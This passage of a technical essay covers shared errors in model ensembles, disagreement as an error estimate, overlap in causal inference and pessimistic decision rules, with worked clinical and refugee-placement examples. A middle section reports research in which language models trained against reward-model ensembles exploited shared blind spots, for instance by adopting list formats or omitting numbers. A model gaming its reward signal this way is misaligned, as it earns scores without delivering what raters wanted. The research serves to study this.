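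A second test avoided the difficulty by using GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers. The answering model solved only 3 per cent of the problems in one attempt. It made 32 attempts at each of 120 test problems, and at least one attempt was correct for about 37 per cent of the problems. Choosing the attempt with the highest average score across all five reward models gave a correct answer for 10 per cent, about 3 percentage points more than choosing with a single model. Taking the lowest score, penalising disagreement or weighting the models by their error patterns gave no detectable improvement over the plain average, though with so few problems the test could have missed small differences.

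These groups were more varied than training runs that differ only in their seeds. Larger models may not be more independent either. According to Afrin and Shihab, Kohli found in 2026 that nine leading language models from seven families, used as judges, were worth only about two independent votes.

### An error that returns with every new dataset

Models can share an error even when each is trained on different records. Bastani and colleagues show this with ridge regression, a form of linear regression that adds a penalty for large coefficients. In their example, an agency places refugees in location A or location B. Each refugee has one characteristic x, which follows a standard normal distribution, and the true outcome is bx plus noise, with b > 0. The location has no effect, so no placement rule is better than any other.

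Almost all past refugees went to location B. Write t = 1 for B and t = 0 for A. To allow for the possibility that the best location depends on the person, the model predicts

β₁t + β₂x + β₃tx.

The correct coefficients are β₂ = b and β₁ = β₃ = 0, so the model can represent the truth. But in nearly every record t is 1, which makes x and tx the same number. The records from location B therefore determine only the sum β₂ + β₃, which is b. The penalty determines how b is split between the two coefficients, because it is proportional to the sum of their squares. That sum is b² if one coefficient is b and the other is 0, but only (b/2)² + (b/2)² = b²/2 if the split is even. If the penalty outweighs the few records from location A, the model therefore learns values close to b/2 for both β₂ and β₃.

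This makes no difference for location B, since the two halves add up to the correct prediction bx. For location A, where tx is zero, the model predicts only bx/2. The table shows the result for b = 1.

| x | Predicted at A | Predicted at B | True outcome at either | Placement | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 | A | 1.0 |
| −1 | −0.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 | A | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | B | 0 |
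| 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | B | 0 |

The model is too pessimistic about location A for refugees with positive x and too optimistic for those with negative x. The argmax rule sends only refugees with negative x there, so it uses the optimistic predictions and never the pessimistic ones. The average overestimate is 0.4b among the refugees sent to A and, over all refugees,

b / (2√(2π)) ≈ 0.2b.

The true average outcome is zero under every rule, so the entire predicted gain of 0.2b is false. The error would be hard to detect in held-out records. If 1 per cent of them come from location A and b = 1, the wrong split adds 0.0025 to a mean squared error of 1 from noise.

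The split depends on how strong the penalty is relative to the evidence from location A. If 1 per cent of refugees are in A, b = 1 and the number of records is unlimited, we can calculate the coefficients exactly for a penalty that adds λ times the sum of their squares to the mean squared error.

| λ | β₂ | β₃ | False gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
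| 0.001 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Analysts cannot simply set λ to zero, because with a limited number of records the two coefficients would then vary widely from one dataset to the next. The penalty reduces this visible variation but introduces an error that stays much the same across datasets.

Bastani and colleagues prove that models trained on independently drawn datasets become practically identical as the datasets grow, and so do the gains they predict. Their prediction error on new records from the same source approaches zero, but the false gain stays above a lower bound that approaches b/(3√(2π)), or about 0.13b. In the proof, location A becomes rarer as the number of records increases, and the penalty shrinks only slowly. If the share of refugees in A stayed fixed and the penalty shrank to zero, the false gain would eventually disappear.

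This result undermines seed comparisons more than it may seem. Reseeding keeps the records fixed, and ridge regression, like the clinic's model, has a seed variance of zero. A new dataset changes which refugees arrive, where the agency sends them and how noise affects each outcome. Retraining on new data would have exposed the error in the clinic's prediction for treatment C, which depended on the chance outcomes of four patients. In the refugee example, models trained on different datasets still make the same error. Using a second model, trained on fresh records, to value the rule chosen by the first does not help either, because the second model wrongly favours the same choice.

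Bastani and colleagues reviewed 53 papers in the journal *Management Science* that used a predictive model to estimate the benefit of a learned rule, and found that 19 cited the stability of their results as a justification. The ridge example is deliberately simple and doesn't show how large the error is in those papers. However, a simulation of refugee placement by the same researchers also produced false gains that were stable.

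### Where shared errors come from

Comparing models can expose an error only if the models differ in whatever caused it. Runs that differ only in their seeds usually share all the sources of error in the table.

| Source of shared error | Example | What would have to change to expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | a straight line fitted to a tent-shaped outcome | the type of model |
| Regularisation | the ridge penalty | the kind or strength of the penalty |
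| Pretraining | reward models fine-tuned from one language model | the pretrained model |
| Biased labels | raters who favour long answers whatever their quality | the raters, or the outcome they judge |
| Unmeasured confounding | records that omit how ill a patient was | the way patients get their treatment, or the contents of the records |

More flexible models reduce the problems caused by architecture but are usually regularised. Bastani and colleagues point out that random forests average many decision trees, which pulls uncertain estimates towards zero. Gradient boosting adds up many small trees and inherits their biases.

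Models that share pretraining data can be less independent than they seem. In an experiment discussed by Eisenstein and colleagues, Bai and others trained two reward models on separate halves of their preference data, then optimised a language model against one and measured the result with the other. Both reward models started from language models with the same pretraining data, so they could share errors, and the second model's scores could understate the damage done by optimising against the first.

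Confounding can mislead every model even where data are plentiful. Suppose half of a hospital's patients have a mild illness and recover 80 per cent of the time, while the other half have a severe illness and recover 40 per cent of the time. A drug has no effect on either group, but doctors give it to 90 per cent of the mild cases and 10 per cent of the severe ones. The records don't include severity. Among patients who took the drug, 76 per cent recovered, compared with 44 per cent of the others. Every model trained on these records will learn a benefit of about 32 percentage points. With 10,000 patients, half of them on the drug, the standard errors of both rates are below one percentage point. Models trained with different seeds, on resampled data or on new datasets from the same hospital would all show the same false benefit.

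### Answer styles that whole ensembles overrated

Eisenstein and colleagues looked for shared errors in the ensembles from their seed experiment, each made up of five reward models with different pretraining seeds. They used reinforcement learning to train language models against an ensemble's average score and against its individual members, and found five ways the answers changed dramatically.

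| Task | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Helpful answers | the share of answers in list format rose to about 50 per cent |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | summaries became twice as long |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | the longest sequence of characters shared with the post doubled |
| Factual news summaries | summaries became shorter |
| Factual news summaries | fewer summaries contained numbers |

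The list format is the clearest example of a preference that raters had not expressed. In the human preference data, lists made up about 8 per cent of both the preferred and the rejected answers. Yet they made up roughly 50 per cent of outputs with three of the five individual reward models and with the ensemble. On Reddit summaries, raters slightly preferred longer texts and more copying, but training exaggerated both preferences far beyond their level in the data.

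The factual summaries show how independently trained reward models can share a weakness. The reward models for this task scored whether the article supported the summary. A summary that leaves out figures and details has fewer claims that could be wrong, so omitting them was an easy way to get a high score from every reward model. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that this is why ensembles improved results only slightly on this task.

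Their general explanation is that an ensemble's uncertainty estimates tend to be good for cases near the boundary between good and bad answers, but too low for cases far from the training data. Reinforcement learning can move answers away from the boundary into areas where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction. The experiment measures style, not whether people disliked the lists or the longer summaries. It does show that every member of an ensemble can reward answers very different from its training examples, with no disagreement between members to serve as a warning.

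### Disagreement as an estimate of test error

Still, there is good evidence that disagreement can measure error in some settings. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of image classifiers and counted how often the two gave different labels to new images. This can be done without knowing the correct labels. If each network is wrong on a share ε of the images, the share on which they disagree could be anywhere from 0, if both make the same mistakes, to 2ε, if they never err on the same image. In practice it was close to ε. The table gives averages for networks trained on 10,000 images from CIFAR-10.

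| What differed between the networks | Test error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the training images | 33.5% | 30.2% |
| Training images | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Training images and initial weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |

The rate of disagreement between networks that differed only in their seed came within about 3 percentage points of the true error. Jiang and colleagues found similar results on two other image collections. Disagreement also tracked even the small differences in error between networks of different width or depth.

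They explain the match by calibration. An ensemble is calibrated if, among all the cases in which a share q of its members choose a certain label, that label is correct with frequency q. Consider a task with two labels and the cases in which 70 per cent of the runs choose "recovers". Two random runs disagree on such a case with probability

0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42.

If the ensemble is calibrated, 70 per cent of these patients recover. A randomly chosen run is wrong 30 per cent of the time about patients who recover and 70 per cent of the time about those who don't. Its overall error rate is therefore 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, which is also the rate at which two runs disagree, because the true outcome behaves like the vote of one more run.

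Assuming calibration rules out the case where all runs agree on a wrong choice. When all runs agree, q is 1, and a calibrated ensemble must always be right. An uncalibrated ensemble can unanimously predict recovery for a group of patients of whom only 40 per cent recover, so that its disagreement is 0 and its error rate is 60 per cent. Jiang and colleagues prove that the difference between disagreement and test error cannot exceed a measure of calibration error, but they do not explain when training produces calibrated ensembles.

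Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the argument is circular. To know that disagreement estimates the error on a new kind of data, one must know that the ensemble is calibrated on those data. Checking calibration requires correct labels, and anyone who has the labels can measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty but consider it reasonable to assume calibration for data like the training data.

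Kirsch and Gal tested whether calibration can be assumed by training 25 networks on CIFAR-10. They evaluated the ensemble on new CIFAR-10 images and on CINIC-10, which adds shrunken ImageNet photographs in the same ten classes. Calibration worsened as they included images on which the networks disagreed more, even within CIFAR-10, and it was markedly worse on CINIC-10, so the guarantee is weakest for disputed or unfamiliar images, where a developer most needs it.

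The match between disagreement and test error held up better than the explanation for it. Kirsch and Gal found that test error still rose almost linearly with disagreement, and that the gap between the two levelled off. Jiang and colleagues trained each network on one of four styles of image (photographs, paintings, cartoons or sketches) and tested it on all four, with the same seven kinds of object in each. With pretrained networks, disagreement roughly matched the error for nine of the twelve combinations of different styles. The exceptions were networks trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, and networks trained on sketches and tested on photographs. The disagreement rates alone could not have identified these exceptions in advance.

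Even if disagreement between runs matches error on average, it can be lower than error for the option a decision rule chooses. Jiang and colleagues note that error is higher than disagreement on many individual images and lower on many others, and that these differences happen to cancel out. An argmax rule doesn't choose at random from these cases. When all runs score an option too highly, its high average score makes it likely to be chosen. The evidence from image classifiers also may not carry over to reward models. According to Afrin and Shihab, Gleave and Irving found that disagreement among their language reward models was only weakly related to error. Collecting new labels where the models disagreed worked no better than choosing cases at random.

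### Good options with high disagreement

Disagreement between runs can also make a good option look bad. Suppose five runs predict recovery rates of 0.95, 0.55, 0.80, 0.65 and 0.75 for a rare treatment with a true rate of 0.75. Their standard deviation is 0.15, but their average of 0.74 is close to the true rate. If a clinic rejects the rare treatment because of this disagreement and instead uses the best common treatment, which has a recovery rate of 0.60, the recovery rate is 15 percentage points lower than it could have been.

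In this example the errors are specific to each run, so averaging removes most of them. The clinic cannot tell this from the predictions, because the same five numbers would appear if the true rate were 0.45 and all the runs shared an error of 0.29. In that case, rejecting the treatment would be correct.

Discarding every option with high disagreement may therefore remove good options while keeping bad ones that all the models overrate. How often this happens depends on whether shared and individual errors occur in the same places. They do for edge-of-reach states, where Sims and colleagues found both large errors and strong disagreement. Disagreement is a useful warning there, although it doesn't measure the shared error. In the list format and the ridge example, shared error occurs without much disagreement.

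### High and low seed variance

If an option has shared error c, the expected squared error of a single run is c² plus the seed variance. Seed variance therefore sets a minimum for the typical error but no maximum. With a seed standard deviation of 0.30, a run is typically off by at least 0.30, and a shared error of 0.16 would raise this to 0.34. Disagreement between classifiers also sets only a minimum. If two classifiers disagree on 30 per cent of cases, at least one of them is wrong in each of those cases, so their average error rate must be at least 15 per cent. Classifiers can have any error rate and still agree on every case.

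High seed variance is a sufficient reason to distrust one run's forecast for the option it chose, but it does not show that the option is worse than the alternatives. It also means that new records of that option would be valuable, so it may be a reason to try the treatment on a few patients if a clinic can do so safely.

Low seed variance means that retraining would probably lead to the same choice and that averaging more runs would improve the forecast very little. Money is then better spent on measuring outcomes, or on models that differ in architecture, pretraining or data, than on further runs. Whether low variance also suggests that the prediction is accurate depends on the records. If there are many records of the option in similar situations, and they include whatever influenced both the choice and the outcome, then the records are good evidence for the prediction and the agreement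 between runs is consistent with them. If nobody has tried the option, any agreement comes from assumptions the networks share, which may be right or wrong.

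## How does the overlap assumption say which options the data can judge?

Training runs can give similar predictions for an option that nobody has tried, so it helps to check how often the logging policy chose that option for similar patients. Causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of actions, has a formal condition on this frequency called overlap, or positivity.

### Two assumptions

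Write p(a|x) for the propensity of option a in situation x, and Y(a) for the outcome a patient would have under option a. Overlap means that

p(a|x) > 0

for every option under consideration and every situation that can occur. Strict overlap sets a floor η above zero and requires p(a|x) ≥ η. With only two options, each propensity must then lie between η and 1 − η.

Overlap is used together with unconfoundedness, the assumption that among patients with the same recorded characteristics x, the choice of option is unrelated to the outcomes Y(a). This holds if the records contain everything that influenced both the choice and the outcome. *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) traces both assumptions to a 1983 paper by Rosenbaum and Rubin.

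Together, the assumptions turn a question about what would happen into one about what did happen:

Q\*(x,a) = E[Y(a) | x] = E[Y(a) | x, a chosen] = E[Y | x, a chosen].

The second equality uses unconfoundedness, and the third holds because the observed outcome of a patient who took a is Y(a). The last expression is the average outcome of the patients with characteristics x who took option a. If the propensity is zero, there are no such patients and the average is undefined.

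A trial that assigns options at random satisfies both assumptions, because the researchers set the propensities. With records from other sources, a developer can check for missing overlap but can't rule out an unrecorded cause from the records alone.

### What fills the gap

Suppose doctors never give a drug to patients over 80, who make up a fifth of all patients, and 70 per cent of the younger patients recover on it. If everyone took the drug, the recovery rate would be

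0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × u,

where u is the unknown rate for patients over 80. Since u can be anything from 0 to 1, the result lies between 0.56 and 0.76. A million more records from the same doctors would not narrow this range. A model nevertheless gives a single prediction for a patient of 90. As with the sine curve and the polynomial, the model's form supplies the answer.

Methods without an outcome model have the same problem. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) examines methods that estimate a rule's value by reweighting the records in which the logging policy made the same choice as the rule. An option with a propensity of zero has no such records, so it adds nothing to the total, as if its reward were zero.

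Whether that is cautious depends on the scale of the rewards. Suppose rewards range from −1 to 0, and a rule takes an unsupported option with a reward of −1 in 70 per cent of cases and earns 0 in the rest. Its true value is −0.7, but the method estimates 0, the best possible value, and ranks it above a fully supported rule worth −0.1. Adding 1 to every reward changes the estimates to 0.3 and 0.9, so the method ranks the better rule first. Sachdeva and colleagues prove that such failures can persist with infinite data. In their experiments, the method did much worse when rewards ranged from −1 to 0 than when they ranged from 0 to 1.

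### Never and rarely

*Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (Koo, Stuart and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of overlap violation. A violation is structural if an option cannot occur in a given situation, and practical if it can occur but the records hardly contain it. More records help only with practical violations.

Ring and Schomaker (2025), in *A Diagnostic to Find and Help Combat Positivity Issues*, argue that truly impossible options are rare in medicine, because a patient might still take a drug that is illegal or unsafe for them. They therefore treat both kinds of violation in a given dataset as a lack of data. Where an option really is impossible, it may not be clear what its outcome would mean, a point that *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) attributes to King and Zeng.

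Computer programs produce propensities of exactly zero much more easily than doctors do. A program that always recommends its top-rated film gives every other film a propensity of zero, although it could have shown any of them. Its developers can fix this by letting it sometimes choose at random. But if a drug has a propensity of zero because it would kill the patient, it does not belong among the options.

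The overlap needed also depends on the rule. Ring and Schomaker describe a rule that assigns 5 grams of a drug to women and 3 grams to men. Estimating its value requires data on women who took 5 grams and men who took 3, but not the reverse. An argmax rule's choices aren't fixed until training, so it needs overlap for every option it might choose.

### Five records from 500 patients

Suppose a rule picks an option with a propensity of 0.01 for each of 500 patients. On average, only five of them actually received it. Each of these five stands for 1/0.01 = 100 patients. If half of all patients would recover with this option, the standard error of the estimated recovery rate is

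√(0.5 × 0.5 / 5) ≈ 0.22,

so a 95 per cent interval covers nearly the whole range from 0 to 1. An option with a propensity of 0.5 would have about 250 records and a standard error of 0.03. To estimate the rare option equally well, the clinic would need about 25,000 patients. The number of records also varies by chance, and about one dataset in eight would contain two or fewer.

When the weights differ, a common measure of how much information the records hold is the effective sample size,

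n_eff = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

Five records with a weight of 100 each have an effective sample size of 500² / 50,000 = 5. If we add 500 patients for whom the rule's choice has a propensity of 0.5, about 250 of their records match the rule, each with a weight of 2. The weights then sum to 1,000 and their squares to 51,000, so the effective sample size is about 20, although about 255 records match the rule. The five heavily weighted records dominate the estimate, and its standard error is still 0.11.

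In *Distribution-Free Assessment of Population Overlap in Observational Studies*, Lei, D'Amour and colleagues use a stricter measure for treatments with two options. They multiply the number of patients by the smallest propensity of either option. The result for these 1,000 patients is 10, because the measure counts every patient as if they belonged to the worst-covered group.

A better method cannot avoid this imprecision without further assumptions. D'Amour and colleagues give a lower limit for the variance of an estimated average treatment effect. It applies in large samples to a broad class of methods that do not assume a particular form for the outcome. With n patients and a treatment propensity of p(x), the limit is 1/n times the average over patients of

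Var(Y(1)|x)/p(x) + Var(Y(0)|x)/(1 − p(x)) + (τ(x) − τ)²,

where τ(x) is the effect for patients with characteristics x and τ is the overall average. With p(x) = 0.01, outcome rates of one half and the same effect for everyone, the first term is 25, the second is 0.25 and the third is 0. For 500 patients, this again gives a standard error of 0.22. If p(x) can come arbitrarily close to zero, the first term can grow without limit, which is why many methods require a floor η.

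### Checking for overlap

Analysts usually start with a propensity plot. They train a model to estimate each patient's probability of being treated, called the propensity, then draw one histogram of the propensities for treated patients and another for untreated patients. At propensities where only one histogram has any patients, the data cannot support a comparison. The plot depends on the quality of the propensity model, unless a program chose the options and logged the probabilities it used.

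The accuracy of a model that predicts which option each patient received also shows how much overlap there can be. D'Amour and colleagues prove that under strict overlap, where each of two options has a probability of at least η for every patient, no classifier can predict the choice with accuracy above 1 − η. If a model predicts the choice correctly for 97 per cent of new patients, η cannot be much above 0.03.

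When propensities are logged, Sachdeva and colleagues offer a way to estimate how often a particular rule chooses supported options. Each record whose option matches the rule's choice gets a weight of one over its propensity, and every other record gets zero. If the rule chooses only supported options, the weights average 1 in the long run. A long-run average of 0.8 would mean that a fifth of its choices are unsupported. But this check is unreliable when propensities are small. In the example with 500 patients and a propensity of 0.01, the average weight has a standard deviation of 0.44.

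For continuous doses, exact matches are too rare to count, so Ring and Schomaker measure how much data lies close to each combination that the analysis has to predict. The user must decide what counts as close and how much data is enough, and these decisions depend on how far they trust a model to extrapolate.

### Remedies that change the question

When overlap is poor, analysts can change the patients, the options or the form of the answer.

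| Remedy | What the analyst does | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trimming | drops patients whose propensity is close to 0 or 1 | What is the effect for patients who might have received either option? |
| Overlap weights | counts each patient in proportion to p(1 − p) | What is the effect, mainly for patients whose treatment was hard to predict? |
| Supported options only | removes options with too low a propensity for the patient | Which option is best among those the logging policy used for such patients? |
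| Nearest supported dose | replaces an unsupported dose by the closest supported one | What happens if we aim for this dose and get as close as the records allow? |
| Smoothness bounds | keeps the dose and reports a range | What does this dose do, if outcomes change no faster than a stated limit? |

**Trimming** discards patients with, for example, a propensity below 0.1 or above 0.9. The estimate becomes more precise but describes only the patients who remain. Koo and colleagues call such changes of target "moving the goalposts", a phrase they take from Crump and colleagues' 2009 paper on limited overlap. A decision rule that uses trimming gives some patients no recommendation.

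**Overlap weights** avoid a sharp cut-off. Treated patients get a weight of 1 − p and untreated patients a weight of p, where p is the propensity, so each kind of patient counts in proportion to p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.01. No weight can exceed 1, whereas ordinary weighting would give some records a weight of 100. However, patients for whom the doctors nearly always made the same choice hardly affect the result, so the result is weak evidence about whether that choice was right.

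**Restricting the options** keeps every patient but prevents the rule from choosing unsupported options. Sachdeva and colleagues tested this on image classification and credit-card fraud data, setting every propensity below 0.01 to zero. The restriction performed poorly, probably because it often removed the best option. It also forbids an option in one situation even if there are many records of similar options in similar situations.

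A looser restriction did better, performing well on both datasets. It lets the rule make at most a share κ of its choices among unsupported options. If outcomes lie between 0 and 1 and κ is 0.1, those choices can contribute at most 0.1 to the rule's value. Filling the gaps with a model's predictions also worked well on both datasets, but it did much worse when the researchers hid some input features from the model. The looser restriction needs no such model and was unaffected.

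**Moving the dose** suits treatments that can take any value in a range. In *Feasible Dose–Response Curves for Continuous Treatments Under Positivity Violations*, Bao and Schomaker (2025) studied how the risk of treatment failure depends on the concentration of the drug efavirenz in the blood of children with HIV in Zambia and Uganda. Children who break the drug down quickly rarely reach high concentrations on normal doses, and those who break it down slowly may never have low ones.

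For each child, Bao and Schomaker define a supported range from the concentrations that are most common among similar children. If the target concentration lies outside this range, the analysis uses the nearest value inside it. For example, if a child's supported range is 0.5 to 2 mg/L, a target of 4 mg/L becomes 2 mg/L. They also report the non-overlap ratio, which is the share of children for whom a target is unsupported.

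Most of their data lay between about 1 and 3.5 mg/L, so the new curve differs from the usual one mainly outside these values. Higher concentrations may still have a further effect where the curve is flat at high targets, because the analysis may have assigned few children a higher concentration. The supported range also does not depend on the size of the dataset, since a range defined to cover 95 per cent of the concentrations expected in similar children does so whether there are a hundred records or a million.

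### Bounds from a smoothness assumption

Koo and colleagues keep the original question and give a range of possible answers. They mark out a region with enough data and assume that the average outcome changes by at most L for each unit of distance. The outcome at an unsupported point then differs from the outcome at the nearest point in the region, called the anchor, by at most

L × distance to the anchor.

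Suppose the recovery rate at the anchor is 0.60, the dose in question is two standard deviations away, and L is 0.15 per standard deviation. The rate at that dose must then lie between 0.30 and 0.90. If L were 0.05, it would lie between 0.50 and 0.70. The range widens as the dose moves away from the data, but a single prediction would not show this.

They applied the method to 259 mothers in California, using measurements of seven classes of pesticide and later cases of high blood pressure. If all seven exposures fell by up to 20 per cent, at least 97 per cent of the resulting combinations would remain within the region with data. Exposures to several of the pesticides are strongly correlated, so reducing neonicotinoids alone would put more combinations outside the region, about a quarter after a 5 per cent reduction and nearly half after a 20 per cent reduction.

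For neonicotinoids, the standard method found a protective effect at every reduction, with confidence intervals that excluded zero. With L = 0.15, the new intervals included zero for reductions of 5 per cent or more. The apparent evidence for larger reductions therefore came from extrapolation. The method's formal guarantee does not cover this application, because the researchers used the whole sample to define the region.

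In simulations, the standard method's 95 per cent intervals contained the true value as little as 60 per cent of the time, and the new ones did so at least 95 per cent of the time. But the result depends on L, and we cannot learn from the data how fast outcomes change outside the region. Koo and colleagues chose L = 0.15 from the steepest changes inside it. When they set L to a quarter of the correct value in the simulations, coverage fell to 93 per cent on average and below 95 per cent in four of six settings.

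### Many patient characteristics

Analysts often adjust for more patient characteristics to make unconfoundedness more plausible. But the more they know about a patient, the better they can predict which treatment the patient received.

Suppose half of all patients receive a treatment and their records contain 100 independent yes-or-no characteristics. Each is present in 60 per cent of treated patients and 40 per cent of the others, so no single one predicts treatment well. A "yes" multiplies the odds of treatment by 1.5 and a "no" divides them by 1.5. A typical treated patient has 60 "yes" and 40 "no" answers, which gives odds of 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300 to 1, and a propensity of 0.9997. With only ten of the characteristics, the propensity would be 0.69.

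D'Amour and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Strict overlap limits how much the treated and untreated groups can differ on average, and the limit shrinks as the number of characteristics d grows. If half of the patients receive treatment and the characteristics are independent within each group, with a standard deviation of 1, then their result implies

average difference in means ≤ (1 − 2η) / √(d η(1 − η)).

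| Number of characteristics | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest average difference with η = 0.1, in SDs | 0.84 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Largest average difference with η = 0.01, in SDs | 3.11 | 0.98 | 0.31 | 0.10 |

In the example with 100 characteristics, the groups differ by 0.41 standard deviations on each one, which is already more than a floor of 0.1 allows. With thousands of independent characteristics, strict overlap requires the groups to be almost as similar as in a randomised trial.

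The limit is less severe if the characteristics are highly correlated, as repeated measurements of a patient's blood pressure are. Overlap can also hold if the choice of treatment depends on only a few features of the patient, even when the records contain many more.

Leaving characteristics out improves overlap but can bring confounding back. In the earlier example, doctors gave an ineffective drug mainly to mild cases. If the records include severity, the propensities are 0.9 for mild cases and 0.1 for severe ones, and comparing patients of equal severity correctly shows no benefit. Without severity, every patient appears to have a propensity of 0.5, so overlap looks perfect, but the drug falsely appears to help again.

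Analysts can safely leave out a characteristic that influences the choice but has no other connection with the outcome. Including it worsens overlap without reducing confounding. Identifying such characteristics requires medical knowledge as well as data.

Flexible machine-learning methods can use many characteristics without assuming a simple form for the outcome, but D'Amour and colleagues warn that this flexibility makes them highly sensitive to poor overlap. Poor overlap also affects decision rules. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give an upper limit on the loss from such a rule, and that limit grows as the smallest propensity falls.

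### Withholding recommendations when the model is uncertain

In *Identifying Causal-Effect Inference Failure with Uncertainty-Aware Models*, Jesson, Shalit and colleagues (2020) treat missing overlap as a distribution shift, a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is used on. A model of outcomes under treatment is trained only on treated patients. If doctors never treat a certain kind of patient, the model has to predict outcomes for patients unlike any in its training data.

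Their method measures how much the estimated treatment effect varies across plausible networks. They keep dropout switched on during prediction, so each of 100 passes uses a different random set of units. They then compute the variance, across passes, of the difference between the predicted outcomes with and without treatment. When this variance is above a threshold, the system makes no recommendation and leaves the decision to a person.

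Jesson and colleagues compared this approach with withholding recommendations based on propensity and with withholding them at random. They first built a dataset in which images of handwritten digits stand for patients. The treatment changes the outcome from 1 to 0 for odd digits and from 0 to 1 for even ones.

| Digit | Images | Treated images | Propensity of treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 6,000 | about 667 | 0.11 |
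| 2 | about 667 | all | 1 |
| each other digit | about 667 | about 333 | 0.50 |

The twos have no overlap, so a good method should withhold recommendations for them first. The nines have a low propensity but twice as many treated images as any other digit with overlap, and even more untreated ones. Propensity-based methods tend to withhold recommendations for nines and make them for digits with far fewer records.

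When half of the recommendations were withheld, one of the networks had a typical error in its estimated effects of 0.29 if those withheld were chosen at random, 0.23 if they were chosen by propensity and 0.03 if they were chosen by uncertainty. The shares of wrong recommendations were 1.1, 0.7 and 0.0 per cent, respectively. These shares differed little because the effects were so large that even inaccurate estimates usually had the right sign.

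The other tests used two standard benchmarks with real patient characteristics. IHDP combines data on 747 children from a study of home visits with simulated outcomes. ACIC 2016 has 4,802 observations, with both treatments and outcomes simulated. In a variant of IHDP, the researchers removed children of unmarried mothers from the training data and hid the mothers' marital status from the models. The table shows the typical error in the effects estimated by a pair of networks, one trained on treated cases and the other on untreated cases, much like the models Hölscher and colleagues used for kidney patients.

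| Dataset | Share withheld | Random | Propensity | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IHDP | 10% | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| IHDP without unmarried mothers in training | 50% | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| ACIC 2016 | 10% | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.5 |

Withholding based on uncertainty gave the lowest error for all six types of model on all three datasets. The largest gain came when a whole group was missing from the training data. A propensity score compares the treatments given to similar patients, so it isn't designed to detect when there are no similar patients.

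These tests favour the method in some respects. The outcomes were artificial in every dataset, and the only hidden confounding, if any, came from the missing marital status. The evaluation also does not penalise withholding a recommendation, although the person who decides instead may choose badly. Dropout samples only some of the networks that could fit the data, so predictions from different passes can be similar and still wrong.

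### Where propensity and model uncertainty differ

The expected number of records for an option among patients of one kind is

total records × share of patients of that kind × propensity.

The expected number of treated nines is 12,000 × 0.5 × 0.11, or about 667. The propensity is only one of these three factors, so a low propensity can wrongly suggest a shortage of data for a common kind of patient, and a moderate one can fail to show a real shortage for a rare kind. Model uncertainty can reflect all three factors, but only through how much the networks disagree.

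| Case | Propensity | Model uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| common patients, rarely treated, many records in total | warns unnecessarily | usually low |
| rare patients, both options equally common, few records | no warning | usually high |
| patients unlike any in the data | unreliable | usually high |
| untried option, networks extrapolate differently | warns | high |
| untried option, networks share an error | warns | low |
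| unrecorded cause of both choice and outcome | no warning | no warning |

The refugee example from Bastani and colleagues belongs in the fifth row, because a count of past placements would have shown that hardly anyone had gone to location A.

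## What do conservative objectives guarantee, and what do they cost?

If past doctors rarely used an option, a developer can remove it or leave the decision to a person. A conservative objective instead keeps every option but lowers the estimated value of those with little data, so a rarely used option can still be chosen if its results are good enough. Researchers often call this approach pessimism. Its simplest form, selection by lower confidence bound, subtracts a margin for uncertainty from each estimate and chooses the option with the highest resulting value.

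In the clinic, three of the four patients on treatment C had recovered. The standard error (SE) of a recovery rate among n patients is at most 0.5/√n, which gives the following lower bounds.

| Treatment | Patients | Estimate | Largest SE | Estimate − 1 SE | Estimate − 2 SE | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 280 | 0.611 | 0.030 | 0.581 | 0.551 | 0.60 |
| B | 116 | 0.638 | 0.046 | 0.592 | 0.545 | 0.65 |
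| C | 4 | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.40 |

The rule rejects C with either margin. With a margin of one standard error, it picks B, the best treatment. With a margin of two, it picks A, which has more records than B but a recovery rate 5 percentage points lower.

### A proof in three lines

Write Q\*(π) for the true value of a decision rule π, the average outcome if everyone followed it. Q(π) is the estimate of that value and b(π) is the margin. Suppose that every estimate is within its margin of the truth, so |Q(π) − Q\*(π)| ≤ b(π) for all rules. Let π\* be the best rule and π̂ the one with the highest Q(π) − b(π). Then

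Q\*(π̂) ≥ Q(π̂) − b(π̂)

≥ Q(π\*) − b(π\*)

≥ Q\*(π\*) − 2b(π\*).

The first line holds because the estimate for π̂ is too high by at most b(π̂), the second because π̂ has the highest lower bound, and the third because the estimate for π\* is too low by at most b(π\*). The conservative choice therefore loses at most 2b(π\*) compared with the best rule. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, call this inequality folklore because they could not trace it to an earlier paper.

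If a plain maximiser picks the rule π̃, the same assumption gives

loss ≤ b(π\*) + b(π̃).

This limit includes the uncertainty of the rule with the highest predicted value. Nobody knows in advance which rule that will be, so a guarantee has to allow for the largest uncertainty of any rule. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020) prove a general version of this limit in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, and it is large if even one rule is greatly overrated.

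### Overlap for the best rule only

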